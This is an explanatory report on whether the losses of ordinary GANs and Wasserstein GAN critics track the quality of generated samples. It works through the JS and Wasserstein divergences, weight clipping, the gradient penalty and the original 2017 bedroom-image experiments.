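# Does a GAN critic's loss track sample quality? Evaluating generative models without likelihoods

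## What is a GAN critic, and what would it mean for its loss to track quality?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces artificial data, most often images, by training two neural networks against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into samples. The other compares those samples with real data, and its output determines how the generator's weights change. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, using as the second network a discriminator, which outputs the probability that an input is real. The Wasserstein GAN, a 2017 variant, replaces the discriminator with a critic, which outputs an unbounded score.

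Training a neural network means lowering a number called the loss. A falling loss usually means the network is improving, but in an ordinary GAN it means little, because each network's loss depends on the other network, which keeps changing. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) reported that the critic's loss does follow the visible quality of the samples. That would be useful, since GANs lack the usual measure for generative models, the likelihood. Whether it is true depends on what a critic computes and on what "quality" and "track" mean.

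### Likelihood, and why a GAN has none

Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, uses "generative model" for any model that takes a training set drawn from an unknown distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ and learns an estimate of it, $p_{\text{model}}$. Some models supply a formula for the probability density at any point, others can only produce samples, and some do both.

Where the formula exists, the classical way to train is maximum likelihood. Given $m$ training examples $x^{(i)}$, it picks the parameters $\theta$ under which the model assigns the data the highest density:

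$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{\text{model}}(x^{(i)};\theta)$$

The density must integrate to one, so a model that raises it in one place must lower it somewhere else. The same sum, computed on held-out data, gives a score for comparing finished models.

With unlimited data, maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over real data of $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{model}})$. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that this divergence treats two kinds of error very differently. It grows towards infinity if the model gives almost no density to a region full of real data, so it heavily penalises mode dropping (the failure to produce whole kinds of data). But it barely penalises a model for producing things that never occur in the data. Even a good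 likelihood therefore does not directly measure how the samples look.

A GAN generator is an implicit model, which *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) defines as one that specifies only a procedure for generating data. Prescribed models, by contrast, specify a likelihood function. The change-of-variables formula would give the generator's density if the generator were invertible, with as many noise inputs as outputs, but it usually has far fewer inputs. In an example from *From GAN to WGAN* (2019), 100 random numbers determine a 64 by 64 image, which has 4,096 pixels.

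Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the possible outputs of a generator built from the usual layers lie in a collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the noise, and that together these surfaces fill zero volume in the space of images. The outputs therefore have no ordinary density over that space. In the same way, a pen line on a sheet of paper has no area, however much it curls, so no ordinary density over the sheet can describe ink that lies entirely on the line. The proof depends on the structure of the network because continuity alone would not be enough, since some continuous curves fill a square.

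In *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, Shannon (2020) considers a generator with 512 noise inputs and roughly 3 million outputs. The images it can produce lie on a surface of at most 512 dimensions within the much larger output space. Shannon argues that real images never lie exactly on this surface, if only because of sensor noise. The generator therefore assigns a real image a density of zero, and the true log-likelihood is minus infinity. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls a GAN's likelihood "not only intractable, but nonexistent", which is accurate whenever the noise has fewer dimensions than the data.

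Adding random noise to the generator's output restores a density, and Shannon considers this an easy fix. Arjovsky and colleagues are less satisfied with it, citing a case in which the noise level that maximised likelihood was about 0.1 per pixel, for pixel values between 0 and 1. That is enough to blur the picture. Researchers then report the likelihood with the noise but show samples without it, so the reported likelihood and the samples come from different models.

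In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues estimated their GAN's log-likelihood indirectly. They placed a small Gaussian bump on every generated sample and treated their sum as a density. On handwritten digits, they reported a log-likelihood of 225, against 214 for the best competing model. They also warned that such estimates vary a lot and work badly in high dimensions.

### The two-network game

Without a density, training has to rely on comparing two piles of samples. Goodfellow and colleagues set this up as a game with a single objective, where $D$ is the discriminator, $G$ the generator, $z$ the random noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average:

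$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by pushing $D$ towards 1 on real data and towards 0 on generated data. The generator's updates lower it by producing samples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. Training alternates between the two. Early on, when the samples are poor and $D(G(z))$ is close to 0, the second term is nearly flat, so the generator gets only a small gradient. In practice the generator therefore maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

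For a fixed generator with density $p_g$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Substituting this into the objective gives $2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) - \log 4$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL. When the two distributions do not overlap, JS equals its maximum of $\log 2$, no matter how close they are. Arjovsky and colleagues looked for another measure for this reason.

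### The Wasserstein distance, calculated two ways

Their choice was the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, also known as the earth mover's distance. Imagine one distribution as a heap of earth and the other as the shape the heap should take. $W_1$ is the least average distance that the earth has to travel:

$$W_1(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, which specifies how much mass goes from each place to each other place, and the infimum picks out the cheapest plan. For images the search over plans is hopeless. A theorem known as Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same number by another route:

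$$W_1(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The supremum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than the distance between their inputs. $W_1$ is thus the largest difference in mean output between real and generated data that any such function can produce. Averages are easy to estimate from samples, and a neural network, called the critic, can serve as $f$.

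Suppose half the data is at 0 and half is at 1, and a model puts everything at 0. In the transport calculation, half of the model's mass has to move a distance of 1, so $W_1 = 0.5$. The dual calculation gives the same value with the critic $f(x)=x$, whose mean output is 0.5 on the data and 0 on the model. No 1-Lipschitz function gives a larger gap, because the gap is $\tfrac12(f(1)-f(0))$ and $f(1)-f(0)$ cannot exceed 1.

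The critic $f(x)=x+7$ gives the same gap as $f(x)=x$, because "only differences in critic values matter" (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). If the rule allows a slope of 3, the critic $f(x)=3x$ gives a gap of 1.5. Changing the slope limit from 1 to $K$ multiplies the largest possible gap by $K$.

### Training a Wasserstein GAN

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the dual form into the following loop.

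1. Draw 64 real images and 64 noise vectors, and run the noise through the generator.
2. Compute the critic's mean output on the real images minus its mean output on the generated ones, and move the critic's weights a small step in the direction that raises the difference.
3. Clip the critic's weights, so that any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 returns to the nearer end of it.
4. Repeat the first three steps until the critic has had five updates.
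5. Draw 64 new noise vectors and move the generator's weights a small step in the direction that raises the critic's mean output on the generated images. Then start again.

The critic gets five updates for each generator update because the dual form requires the best $f$, which changes whenever the generator does. A discriminator that comes too close to its optimum leaves the generator without a usable gradient. With $W_1$, the gradient becomes more reliable as the critic approaches its optimum, so Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic as close to that point as possible.

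Weight clipping is a substitute for enforcing the Lipschitz condition directly. It keeps every weight inside a fixed box, which limits the critic's slope to some unknown $K$ that depends on the box and the network's architecture. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide box makes the critic slow to train, while a narrow one can make gradients vanish in a deep network.

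Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced clipping with a gradient penalty. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has norm at most 1 everywhere, so they put the gradient directly into the critic's loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

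The gradient can't be checked everywhere, so the procedure pairs each real image with a generated one and checks the gradient at a random point $\hat{x}$ on the straight line between them. The penalty has weight $\lambda = 10$. It applies to slopes below 1 as well as above, because a perfect critic has slope 1 almost everywhere on the real and generated data. The critic also can't use batch normalisation, a common technique that makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch.

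The penalty discourages violations of the slope limit but does not rule them out, and it applies only at sampled points. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses that duality needs the slope limit to hold over the entire space, which a condition on sampled lines does not guarantee. The toy example shows a small effect. Among straight-line critics $f(x)=sx$, the loss $-0.5s + 10(s-1)^2$ is lowest at $s=1.025$, where the gap between the critic's mean outputs is 0.5125 instead of the true distance of 0.5. How far real critics deviate from $W_1$ has to be measured.

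### Which way the loss should move

Signs are easy to confuse here, so this report distinguishes the critic value from the critic loss. The critic value is the critic's average output on real data minus its average output on generated data, and a lower value is meant to indicate better samples. The critic loss is what the critic minimises in training: the negative of the critic value, plus any penalty. In the example above, the critic value is 0.5125, the penalty is about 0.006, and the critic loss is about −0.506.

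When a paper reports that a Wasserstein GAN's loss falls as the samples improve, the falling quantity is the critic value. The critic loss itself rises towards zero, which is why Gulrajani and colleagues plot its negative. The literature is inconsistent about the sign. *Imputation of Longitudinal Data Using GANs* (2025), a review, gives the formula as generated minus real but says the critic maximises it.

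The generator's loss is the negative of the critic's mean output on generated images, which is only one of the two terms in the critic value. Adding 7 to every critic output lowers the generator loss by 7 but leaves the critic value unchanged, so the level of a generator loss curve means nothing by itself.

### What "tracks quality" can mean

*A Generative Deep Learning and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Heat Transfer* (2025) shows how loosely people interpret loss curves. The researchers trained a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty on images of porous materials, and the critic loss settled at about −2.5, which by the usual convention means a critic value of at least 2.5. They took the flat loss curves as evidence of stable training. They also thought the curves might mean that the critic was over-trained, and perhaps that the run was too short, and in the end they looked at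 the images.

*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) divides quality into fidelity, how close the generated data are to real data, and diversity, how much of the real data's range they cover. The model that puts everything at 0 has perfect fidelity, since each of its samples coincides with a real data point, but it misses half of the data. A model with half its mass at −0.5 and half at 1.5 covers both kinds of data but never produces a real point. Its $W_1$ is also 0.5, so a single distance doesn't show whether a model lacks fidelity or diversity. Separate scores have problems too. *Position* (2025) reports that all the fidelity and diversity metrics it examined failed many simple sanity checks.

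"Track" is also ambiguous and can mean at least four different claims. The most modest is that within one training run, samples get better as the critic value falls from checkpoint to checkpoint. Every value comes from the same network under the same clipping, so the unknown factor $K$ does little harm here as long as it stays roughly constant. The main observation of 2017 is a claim of this kind.

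A stronger claim is that the critic value can rank separate runs that share a critic design. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same critic design with two of their generator designs so that the losses would be comparable, and they say they used the value to validate their experiments "repeatedly and without failure". Comparing runs this way also assumes that both critics came about equally close to their optimum and ended up with similar slopes. Clipping doesn't guarantee similar slopes, because it only sets an upper limit.

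Ranking models whose critics differ in design is even harder, and Arjovsky and colleagues declined to claim that the loss could do it. The critics $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=3x$ give values of 0.5 and 1.5 for the same model. A gradient penalty removes much of this arbitrary difference in scale by keeping the critic's slopes near 1, but a small critic network may still fail to detect differences that a larger one would detect.

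The theory doesn't support using the critic's output on a single image as a score for that image, because $W_1$ compares whole distributions. In the toy example, samples at 0 are indistinguishable from half of the real data, but the critic $f(x)=x$ gives them its lowest score because the model produces too many of them.

There is some evidence that a critic's score can track the quality of individual samples. *Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (Shiraishi, Muto and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator to sharpen coarse rainfall maps of a region around Chiba, Japan, and compared the critic's score for each generated map with its score for the real map of the same hour. The three generated maps that outscored their real counterparts by the most showed crisp, well-formed bands of rain. Of the three that scored furthest below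 their real counterparts, two had visibly unnatural patterns. In the third case, the problem seemed to be in the real map, which contained what looked like radar clutter.

Shiraishi and colleagues conclude that the critic agrees well with human perception. Six maps picked from the extremes of a test set of 5,950 are weak evidence for that, and they don't show whether the critic agrees with people on the thousands in between. The setting is also favourable, because every generated map has a real counterpart to be scored against, while an image made from pure noise has none.

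## Why does an ordinary GAN's loss say so little about its samples?

With the best possible discriminator, an ordinary GAN's loss gives the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence between real and generated data. For images, this divergence is usually at its maximum however good the samples are, so the loss is a poor measure of their quality. In practice the discriminator isn't optimal, so the loss also depends on how well the discriminator is trained relative to the generator.

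### From the optimal discriminator to the JS divergence

For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues write the discriminator's objective as a single integral:

$$V(D) = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

An unrestricted discriminator can take any value at one point without affecting its value at another, so we can optimise its output at each point separately. At a point where the real density is $a$ and the generated density is $b$, the best output is the $y$ between 0 and 1 that maximises $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$, which is the maximum because the function is concave. This gives the best discriminator introduced earlier, $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. It outputs 0.75 where real data are three times as dense as generated data, and 0 where only generated data occur.

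The JS divergence compares each distribution with their even mixture, $m = (p_{\text{data}}+p_g)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}},p_g) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m)$$

Since the two densities add up to $2m$, $D^*$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1-D^*$ equals $p_g/2m$. Putting these into the objective, each logarithm contributes a $-\log 2$, and what remains is two KL divergences:

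$$V(D^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m) - 2\log 2 = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}},p_g) - 2\log 2$$

The mixture is always at least half as dense as either distribution, so the ratio inside each KL divergence never exceeds 2, and neither divergence can exceed $\log 2$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is their average, so it can't exceed $\log 2$ either. Arjovsky and colleagues omit the factors of one half from their printed definition, which would double the maximum, but they give the maximum as $\log 2$ and include the halves in a proof in their appendix.

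The best discriminator's objective ranges from $-2\log 2$, about −1.39, when the real and generated distributions are identical, to 0 when they don't overlap. The discriminator's loss is the negative of this, so in theory it should rise from 0 towards 1.39 as the generator improves.

Whether it rises along the way depends on how much the model and the data overlap. Suppose again that the data has half its mass at 0 and half at 1. A model that puts everything at 0 shares a point with the data, and its JS divergence is about 0.22. A model with half its mass at −0.5 and half at 1.5 shares no points with the data, so its JS divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Both models have a $W_1$ of 0.5. Moving the second model's points to −0.01 and 1.01 would cut its $W_1$ to 0.01 but leave its JS divergence at $\log 2$.

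### Two parallel lines

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one adjustable number. The real data are points $(0, Z)$ in the plane, where $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so they fill a vertical line segment. The model produces points $(\theta, Z)$, which fill an identical segment at horizontal position $\theta$. Training should bring $\theta$ to 0.

Turning one segment into the other means moving every point sideways by $|\theta|$, and no plan has a shorter average distance, so $W_1 = |\theta|$. The JS divergence depends only on whether the segments coincide. If they don't, a discriminator can output 1 on the real segment and 0 on the generated one. Both logarithms in the objective are then zero, so $2\,\mathrm{JS} - 2\log 2 = 0$ and $\mathrm{JS} = \log 2$.

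| Distance between the lines | $W_1$ | JS divergence | Best discriminator's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.39 |

The values in the JS column stay the same while the model covers nine tenths of the distance. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions until the lines meet, so it doesn't show the progress either. Gradient descent on the JS divergence would also fail here, because the divergence has zero slope everywhere except at the jump.

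### Why images resemble the lines

Two line segments in a plane are an extreme case, and the argument matters for GANs only if images are similar. Generated images are similar in that they fill no volume in the space of images, just as the segments fill no area in the plane.

For real images the evidence is empirical. Pope, Zhu and colleagues estimated how many variables it takes to describe common image datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), using the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a surface, so the rate of growth gives an estimate of the dimension. The estimates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were between 26 and 43 dimensions, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, they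 were between 9 and 26. To check the method, the researchers applied it to GAN images generated by varying only ten noise inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

They also acknowledge that the underlying hypothesis, that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, is controversial. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies of this kind all find image dimensions orders of magnitude below the pixel count. It adds that one can relax the hypothesis, for instance by assuming only that the data concentrate around such a surface.

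The JS argument still holds when that assumption is relaxed. Even if sensor noise spreads real images over a region with positive volume, they have zero probability of landing on the generator's surface. A function that outputs 0 on that surface and 1 everywhere else would then separate real images from generated ones perfectly, although a neural network might never learn it.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when both distributions lie on thin surfaces, the JS divergence typically equals $\log 2$ however close together the surfaces lie, even if they cross. Two curves in a plane, for example, usually cross at isolated points, which carry no probability. To share any probability, the curves would have to coincide along a whole stretch, and an arbitrarily small random shift of either one destroys such a match. The same holds for surfaces in higher dimensions.

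This theorem allows any discriminator, but a real network might be too limited to be a perfect one. Arjovsky and Bottou therefore tested this with a DCGAN, a convolutional GAN design that was then the usual choice for images. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. The new discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero in all three cases, even after 25 passes, when they considered the samples remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates. A discriminator needs only one reliable difference between real and generated images, and evidently it can use differences that people don't notice.

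### The loss curves of 2017

Arjovsky and colleagues looked for the same effect during ordinary training. They trained standard GANs on 64 by 64 pixel photographs of bedrooms and plotted $\tfrac12 V(D) + \log 2$, where $V(D)$ is the objective that the trained discriminator achieved. This expression equals the JS divergence when the discriminator is optimal and is lower otherwise, so the curve shows a lower bound on the divergence.

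"Wasserstein GAN" reports estimates of the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence for three pairs of networks. When both networks were DCGANs, the samples improved during training while the JS estimate stayed constant or rose. The estimate also rose in the second pair, where the generator was a four-layer fully connected network. In the third, both networks were fully connected, and the estimate went up and down regardless of sample quality. The estimates were often very close to 0.69, the maximum. Near that value, the samples were sometimes recognisable bedrooms and sometimes a single nonsensical image from a collapsed generator. On the same data, the Wasserstein GAN's curves fell as its samples improved.

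The estimate can rise while samples improve because it is only a lower bound on the divergence. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image achieves an objective of −1.39, which gives an estimate of 0, the same as for a perfect generator. If the true divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ throughout training, the gap between the curve and 0.69 reflects only how far the discriminator is from its optimum. The curve then rises because the discriminator is improving, and it contains no information about the generator.

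The generator's loss didn't track sample quality either. With the DCGAN generator, it rose while the samples improved. These GANs used the common variant in which the generator minimises $-\log D(G(z))$, so its loss isn't the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed. Theory gives little reason to expect this loss to be a better measure. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that with an optimal discriminator, and where densities exist, the gradient of this loss is that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JS}$. The JS term has the wrong sign, so it pushes the distributions apart. The KL term runs in the opposite direction from the one in maximum likelihood, so it heavily penalises unrealistic samples but barely penalises mode dropping.

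The 2017 curves are suggestive but weak evidence. They come from a few runs on one dataset, and the researchers judged the samples by eye and were arguing for a rival method. But *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Madan, 2020) also reports that people often partly blame the weak link between the losses and actual progress for the difficulty of training GANs.

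### Each loss depends on a changing opponent

Even without saturation, the loss curves would be hard to interpret. An image classifier's test loss is computed on a fixed set of labelled images, so a lower value means a better classifier. A GAN has no fixed test like this. Goodfellow points out that the generator's loss doesn't use the training data directly. It depends only on how the current discriminator scores the samples, and the discriminator keeps changing as it trains against the generator.

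Suppose the discriminator gives the generator's samples a probability of 0.2 of being real, so the generator's loss is $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61. The generator improves until the same discriminator outputs 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.69. Then the discriminator learns to detect a remaining flaw and gives those samples 0.1. The loss rises to 2.30, higher than at the start, although the samples are better. The loss can also fall without any change in the samples if an update makes the discriminator worse at detecting fakes.

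In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) also attribute the oscillating curves to each network's ability to undo the other's progress. To address this, they evaluate the generator against the strongest discriminator they can find. They freeze the generator, train the discriminator further for a fixed number of steps on reserved data, and measure the objective on a third data set. A related measure, the duality gap, adds a search for the best generator against the current discriminator. It is the difference between the objective values from the two searches, and it is zero when neither network could gain by changing alone.

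On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the value against the strengthened discriminator had a correlation of 0.88 with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for an ordinary GAN. FID is a widely used score that compares images through the features of a pretrained classifier. The duality gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32 for the ordinary GAN, but 0.93 for a GAN variant that limits the discriminator's slope. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted GAN's generator sometimes improved while its discriminator got worse, in which case a measure that combines the two would track neither.

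The strengthened discriminators probably stayed informative because limited training and limited networks kept them from saturating. A perfect discriminator would score 0 against every one of these generators. Across four GAN variants, the strengthened discriminators' objectives ranged from −1.31 to −0.2, on a scale where −1.39 means no detectable difference and 0 means complete separation. A Wasserstein critic's value can similarly depend on the critic being imperfect.

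The extra searches can also fail. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) reports that vanishing gradients can spoil the estimate of the duality gap. It also reports that slightly perturbing the networks before the search, as Sidheekh and colleagues proposed, helps to overcome this.

### Learning can continue while the loss stands still

An ordinary GAN can learn even where the JS divergence is flat. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) tested this on the parallel lines in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*. They trained an ordinary GAN, using the $-\log D$ loss for the generator, and started the model's line parallel to the data's line without touching it. The model's line moved over to the data and settled on it.

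The explanation is that the discriminator a network learns differs from the best possible one, which can be perfectly flat on both lines. For example, a network might learn $D(x) = \sigma(10(0.5 - x))$, which falls smoothly from the data line at 0 to a model line at 1. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. This discriminator gives real points a probability of 0.993 and generated points 0.007, so the JS estimate is 0.686, nearly its maximum. The original loss, $\log(1-D)$, has a slope of only 0.07 at the model's position, so the generator would barely move. The loss $-\log D$ has a slope of 9.9 there, and descending it moves the generator towards the data.

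If the model now moves to 0.1 and the discriminator adapts to $D(x) = \sigma(100(0.05 - x))$, the discriminator again outputs 0.993 on the data and 0.007 on the model. Both losses and the JS estimate are the same as they were at a distance of 1, even though the generator has covered 90% of the distance to the data.

Fedus and colleagues also ran larger versions of the experiment, in which the data lay on a line in a high-dimensional space, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure the remaining error directly. The ordinary GAN still found the line, but its fit became worse than that of other variants as the number of dimensions grew. Results were also worse with 100 discriminator updates per generator update than with 1, 5 or 10. This fits an earlier measurement by Arjovsky and Bottou, who trained new discriminators close to their optimum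 against frozen DCGANs. Gradients from the original loss shrank by orders of magnitude, while those from $-\log D$ became large and noisy, and updates based on the noisy gradients made the samples worse. The saturation argument therefore identifies a real difficulty, but it doesn't establish that learning is impossible.

Fedus and colleagues conclude that the JS divergence describes the equilibrium of the GAN game but not the path the networks take to reach it. Goodfellow had already found signs that the divergence explains less than people assumed, because GANs trained to minimise a KL divergence instead still produced sharp images and covered only a few kinds of data. A flat or rising loss during training is therefore no evidence that the generator has stopped learning, but it isn't evidence of continued learning either, since the collapsed generators of 2017 also gave readings near 0.69.

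Fedus and colleagues added the gradient penalty from the improved Wasserstein GAN to an ordinary GAN and compared the two models on coloured digits, faces and CIFAR-10. The penalty made the ordinary GAN more stable, and it performed about as well as the Wasserstein GAN while using one discriminator update per generator update instead of the Wasserstein GAN's five. Some of the improvement that researchers had credited to the Wasserstein distance may therefore come from the penalty.

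## What did the first Wasserstein GAN experiments show?

Arjovsky and colleagues based their claim that the critic's loss tracks sample quality on three training runs. In two, the critic value fell while the samples improved, and in the third, neither changed. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence, and later writers often repeated the claim without its original caveats.

### Toy distributions

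Before turning to images, Arjovsky and colleagues compared an ordinary discriminator with a weight-clipped critic on two Gaussian distributions, one standing for real data and one for generated data. They trained both networks until neither improved further. The discriminator quickly learned to separate the two distributions, but its output became flat over most of the input range, so a generator would get almost no gradient from it. The critic's output was nearly linear, with a usable slope everywhere, because clipping keeps it from growing faster than linearly.

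*Wasserstein GAN* also proved that the exact $W_1$ changes continuously with the generator's weights. Suppose an update moves every generated image by at most 0.1. Carrying the old images to their new positions is then a transport plan with an average distance of at most 0.1, so the $W_1$ between generated and real data can't change by more than 0.1. The JS divergence has no such limit, which is why it could jump in the parallel-lines example. A curve of the exact $W_1$ would therefore show gradual progress, but a trained critic gives only an estimate of it.

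Meta Research's *Machine learning insights from ICML 2017* (2017), an announcement from the company where Chintala and Bottou worked, shows another toy test, with eight small clusters in a circle. The Wasserstein GAN seemed to learn the circle first and then the individual clusters, and it didn't drop any of them. The test shows what the generator learned, but not whether the critic value tracked it.

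### Three runs on bedroom photographs

For the image experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues used the same 64 by 64 pixel bedroom photographs from the LSUN-Bedrooms collection as for the ordinary GANs. They trained three pairs of networks and plotted the critic value over training, with samples from different stages beside the curve.

| Generator | Critic | Critic value | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
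| Fully connected, 4 layers of 512 units | DCGAN | Fell consistently | Improved |
| DCGAN | DCGAN | Fell quickly | Improved |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | Constant | Constant |

The DCGAN critic was the usual DCGAN discriminator without its final sigmoid. In the failed run, both networks were fully connected and trained with "substantially high learning rates". The researchers don't give those rates, and elsewhere they write that all their experiments used the default settings, including a learning rate of 0.00005.

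The failed run rules out the possibility that the critic value fell in successful runs simply because training went on. In a successful run, the samples improve over time, so their quality correlates with anything else that changes steadily, including the number of updates. If more training were enough to lower the critic value, it should have fallen in the failed run too. Ordinary GANs provide a similar check, since their estimates of the JS divergence stayed flat or rose on the same data even when the samples improved.

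But the failed run differs from the other two in both the critic's design and the learning rates. High learning rates can also stop the critic from learning, which might produce a flat curve whatever the generator does. The run shows that the critic value can stay flat when training fails, but not that a flat curve reliably identifies a failed generator.

Arjovsky and colleagues also mention in passing that training sometimes became unstable when they used high learning rates, or when they trained the critic with Adam, an optimiser that carries over momentum from earlier steps. The loss blew up and the samples got worse. They suspected momentum because Adam's step usually pointed against the current gradient when this happened, and they switched to RMSProp, an optimiser that copes better with a changing objective. These episodes are in some ways a better test of whether loss tracks quality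 than the smooth curves, since both departed from their usual trend. However, the paper doesn't report how many episodes there were or show their curves.

### How the curves were made

The published curves depend on a training detail that the researchers left out of the first version of the paper. According to the notes that came with their code, quoted by the blog Nuit Blanche (2017), the critic got 100 updates instead of the usual five for each of the first 25 generator updates, and once every 500 generator updates after that.

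An untrained critic barely distinguishes real images from generated ones, so its value is near zero even when the generator produces noise. If the critic then learned at the normal pace, the value could rise at first because the critic was still improving. The extra critic updates early in training should shorten this phase, so that the value starts high, when the samples are bad, and falls from there.

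Arjovsky and colleagues also passed all the curves through a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours. This removes short spikes but preserves longer trends. They filtered the ordinary GANs' curves too, so the comparison between the methods is fair in this respect. But the filtered curves don't show how much the raw value jumps from one update to the next, which someone choosing between two nearby checkpoints would need to know.

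The evidence on sample quality is weaker than the evidence on the loss. The researchers judged the samples by eye and didn't have other people rate them. They report no numerical quality score and no correlation coefficient, so "correlation" means only that the curve went down while the pictures got better. Each pair of networks has one curve, and all the curves come from one dataset at one resolution.

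### The caveats in the original paper

Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that the curves "correlate remarkably well with the observed sample quality", and that to their knowledge nobody had shown this for a GAN before. They said researchers would no longer need to stare at samples to spot failures or compare models.

"Wasserstein GAN" did not yet claim to offer a new method for evaluating generative models quantitatively, for two reasons. The critic value contains an unknown scaling factor that depends on the critic's design. A critic of finite size may also miss part of the difference between the distributions, so it is hard to know how close the estimate is to $W_1$.

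Both problems appear in an inequality that Irpan (2017) spells out in a blog post explaining the paper. If clipping limits the critic's slope to $K$, the critic value can be at most $K \cdot W_1$. We can therefore write

$$\text{critic value} = a \cdot K \cdot W_1,$$

where $a$ is the share of the largest possible gap that the critic achieves, between 0 and 1. A critic value of 1.2 could mean a distance of 0.5 with $K = 3$ and $a = 0.8$, or a distance of 2 with $K = 1$ and $a = 0.6$.

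Within one run, $K$ stays the same, but the share $a$ can change. Suppose $K$ is 1 and the generator improves, so that $W_1$ falls from 1.0 to 0.7. If the critic also improves and $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the critic value rises from 0.50 to 0.56, even though the samples are closer to the data. The value follows $W_1$ reliably only if $a$ changes much less than $W_1$ does. The 2017 curves suggest that $a$ was this stable in two runs, if visible quality is a fair guide to $W_1$.

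### The gradient-penalty curve

Gulrajani and colleagues, who included Arjovsky, wanted to show that replacing weight clipping with a gradient penalty preserved the useful loss curve. They trained a model on LSUN bedrooms and plotted the negative critic loss, which is the critic value minus the penalty. In the May 2017 version, they show separate curves for training and validation images over more than 40,000 generator updates. The loss converged towards a minimum.

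They wanted to preserve two properties of the loss: its correlation with sample quality and its convergence. The plot can show only convergence, because it has no samples or quality scores beside the curve. Convergence alone is weak evidence of quality, since the loss was also constant in the failed run of 2017. They show good bedroom images elsewhere in the paper, but a good final result doesn't show that the loss tracked quality during training. After an experiment with 1,000 images of digits, they also warned that "all bets are off" about the correlation once the critic overfits.

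To rank models, Gulrajani and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is based on a pretrained image classifier and is higher for better models. On CIFAR-10 they plotted this score during training for a Wasserstein GAN with clipping, two with the gradient penalty, and an ordinary DCGAN. Their best model without class labels scored 7.86, against 7.72 for the best earlier model in their comparison.

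They used the same score in a larger test of 200 random network designs, training each one both as an ordinary GAN and with the gradient penalty. With the gradient penalty, 189 designs achieved an Inception Score above 5, compared with 42 as ordinary GANs. For scores above 7, the counts were 109 and 6.

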